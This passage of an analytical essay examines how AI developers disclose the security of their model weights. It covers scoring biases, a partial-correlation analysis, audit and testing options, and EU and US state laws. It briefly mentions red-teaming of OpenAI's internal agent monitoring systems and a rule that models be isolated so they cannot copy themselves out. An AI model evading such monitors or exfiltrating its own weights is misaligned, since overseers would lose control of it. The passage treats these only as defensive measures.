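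A company therefore has a good excuse for not disclosing exact limits and exemptions. Not saying which attackers it means to stop is more suspicious, since it could disclose that fairly safely. The main exception is a company with weak security, which would be revealing to criminals that it is an easy target. Silence on this point is therefore not evidence of strong security, even when the company has a good reason for it.

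### Two companies with the same security

Suppose a reviewer looks for ten protections, and companies A and B have the same six. A publishes a full list and admits that it lacks the other four. B mentions two protections that it has and says nothing about the other eight.

| How the reviewer treats protections a company does not mention | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as missing | 60% | 20% |
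| Leaves them out of the calculation | 60% | 100% |
| Gives half credit for each | 60% | 60% |

The first method puts A far ahead and the second puts B far ahead, although the companies are equally secure. Half credit gives the right answer here only because B has four of the eight protections it does not mention. B would also get 60% if it had all ten protections or only two.

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI use something close to the first method. This makes sense because under the second method, any company could get 100% by mentioning only the protections it has. Counting silence as zero also encourages companies to publish more. But the resulting score mixes security with openness, and a reader cannot tell how much of each it reflects.

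### How openness can create a false link

If leaders who speak openly about catastrophe also run more open companies, that alone could produce a correlation between their estimates and security ratings.

Suppose eight companies have the same six protections. Four are open about their security and four say little about it. Three of the open companies have a leader who has stated a catastrophe estimate, but only one of the others does.

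If the reviewer counts silence as zero, companies whose leaders have stated an estimate average (60 + 60 + 60 + 20) ÷ 4 = 50%, and the others average 30%. The correlation between stating an estimate and a company's score is 0.5, even though all eight companies are equally secure. If the reviewer leaves silence out instead, the averages become 70% and 90%, and the correlation −0.5.

An effect of this size would be enough to explain the correlation of 0.51 between leaders' tiers and AI Lab Watch's security scores. We can check this roughly with the site's disclosure scores, which have a correlation of 0.932 with the tiers and 0.416 with the security scores. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related when a third is held constant. Here it is:

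(0.513 − 0.932 × 0.416) ÷ √((1 − 0.932²) × (1 − 0.416²)) ≈ 0.38

Allowing for disclosure lowers the correlation between leaders' catastrophe estimates and weight security from 0.51 to 0.38. The adjusted correlation falls to 0.18 if we put Amodei and Musk in the same tier, and to 0.04 if we put Musk first. With only seven companies, none of these figures is reliable, but they suggest that disclosure could account for much of the apparent link.

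Adjusting for openness could also remove part of the effect we want to measure. A worried leader might tell the company to publish more, and the resulting criticism might lead it to improve its security. Openness would then be one way the leader's belief affects security. To separate these possibilities, we would need a measure of security that does not depend on what companies choose to publish.

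### Ways to learn more without helping thieves

Someone other than the public can examine a company's defenses and report a conclusion. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Method | Who sees the details | What the public would learn | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with a published summary | An independent auditor | Whether the company meets a stated standard | Whether the standard is high enough |
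| Outside testers with internal access | The testers | Whether certain attacks worked | Weaknesses the testers did not look for |
| Confidential report to a government | Officials | Very little, unless officials publish their conclusions | Anything the company leaves out |
| Security certificate | The certifying body | Whether the company passed | Differences between companies that passed |

The governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have no financial interest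 in the developer, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

These audits will check whether companies comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, but each company writes its own framework. A company that promises to stop criminal gangs might fail because it lacks one promised measure, while a company with less secure weights might pass because it promised only to stop lone hackers. To compare companies, auditors would have to hold them all to the same standard, such as the RAND levels.

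**Outside testers** can find out whether a protection works, while an auditor may only confirm that it exists. AI companies gave METR considerable access for two assessments in 2026. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access to OpenAI's systems for three weeks. METR also used Anthropic's internal data for a November assessment of how quickly the company's models are improving. Neither assessment was about weight security, but testers could use similar access to study it. Such a study would also answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND had rated the company without seeing its internal systems.

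Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Redactions like these are less troubling than a company disclosing nothing, because an independent evaluator has seen what is missing, though readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

If testers copied the weights, that would be strong evidence of poor security, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence of good security because a serious attacker could put in much more effort. Two people working for three weeks put in six person-weeks. RAND's reference attacker for SL3 is a team of ten with several months. If that means four months, the team puts in about 170 person-weeks, nearly 30 times as much. Internal access saves testers some of the work a real attacker would have to do, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

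Testing defenses against foreign intelligence agencies probably requires a government's help. Mitch and colleagues studied seven systems for enforcing security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their strictest proposal for AI combines inspections with break-in attempts by government specialists. They expect it to protect best against states, but also to burden companies the most.

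Confidential reports let a company describe its weaknesses without revealing them to the public. Officials who received comparable reports could announce, for example, that three of five companies had reached SL3. But unless the officials named the companies, the public could not compare the results with leaders' catastrophe estimates.

**Certificates** name individual companies. In the industry-run system that Mitch and colleagues describe, an outside auditor would examine each developer, a committee would review the audit, and a public register would list the developers that passed. They warn that a voluntary system might set low standards to attract members. A single pass mark would also hide most of the relevant differences in how well companies protect their weights, so a certificate with several levels would be more useful.

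General security certificates, such as ISO 27001, are even weaker evidence. They show that a company manages information security systematically, but not which class of attacker it could prevent from accessing its weights.

### What the law requires

New laws in Europe and the United States require companies to disclose some information about weight security. The European rules require the most disclosure, but most of the detail goes to officials rather than the public.

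| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement due a year later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Required level of security | Enough to stop the attackers the company names | Whatever its framework promises | Whatever its framework promises |
| What the public sees | A summary, with sensitive details removed | The framework, with redactions | A more detailed framework, with redactions |
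| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, but only if someone dies or is injured |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against hacking and physical theft. CSET describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary way to comply with the act. The act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

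Companies that sign the code agree in Commitment 6 to keep a model secure until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Measure 6.1 requires the company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others it expects. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with lasting access to its weights, which fits poorly with this requirement. The measure does not mention foreign states, so a company might argue that it did not expect them to attack.

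Measure 6.2 requires protections that are good enough to stop the named attackers. An appendix lists the main ones. The company must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for attempts to copy them to unapproved devices
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run background checks on staff who could gain access
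- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable. Some requirements are also flexible. For example, companies need to use confidential computing, which RAND associates with SL4, only "as appropriate".

The company describes all this in a report to the EU's AI Office, usually before it releases the model. The report must explain how the protections compare with relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's work on model weights as an example. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security laws require them. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

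The same report must include the company's estimates of the risks from its model. In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will develop models that reach the next level of danger. The AI Office could therefore check whether companies that expect more danger protect their weights better, but the public does not have the information to do so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", but the natural reading includes any weights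 the company has not published, even if customers can use the model online.

The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protections and then maintaining them. It also leaves out models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

But the law makes some omissions easier to interpret. A company may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A marked redaction suggests that the company has details it wants to keep from thieves, whereas a missing section might mean that it had no details to include. Redactions don't reveal weaknesses the company never wrote down.

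The law also prohibits seriously false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its own framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A claim like xAI's, that its security can stop any motivated attacker who does not work for a state, would therefore be riskier to make now than in 2025.

The duty to report theft is much weaker. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a company's best model, the company would have to report it under this law only if the theft led to death or injury. That harm might come years later, or might be impossible to trace to the stolen weights. The European code is stricter because it treats the theft of weights itself as a serious incident.

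**New York's** *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles California's law but requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". Companies face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so companies do not have to publish anything under it yet. From 2028, a state office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents without naming the companies involved.

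Some disclosures have followed the other laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. We can learn more from them about what companies promise than about which attackers those companies could stop.

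These laws should gradually make ratings more useful for comparing companies. If every large developer has to describe its weight security, a company's willingness to volunteer information will have less effect on its score. A correlation between leaders' catastrophe estimates and security ratings in 2028, when the first Illinois audits are due, would be more convincing than one from 2025.

Congress could still change what companies must publish. In June 2026, a group of representatives released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call. The draft's requirements for the most advanced models closely follow those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal law might therefore require companies to publish similar information, but its final wording would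 determine how much they had to reveal about protecting their weights.
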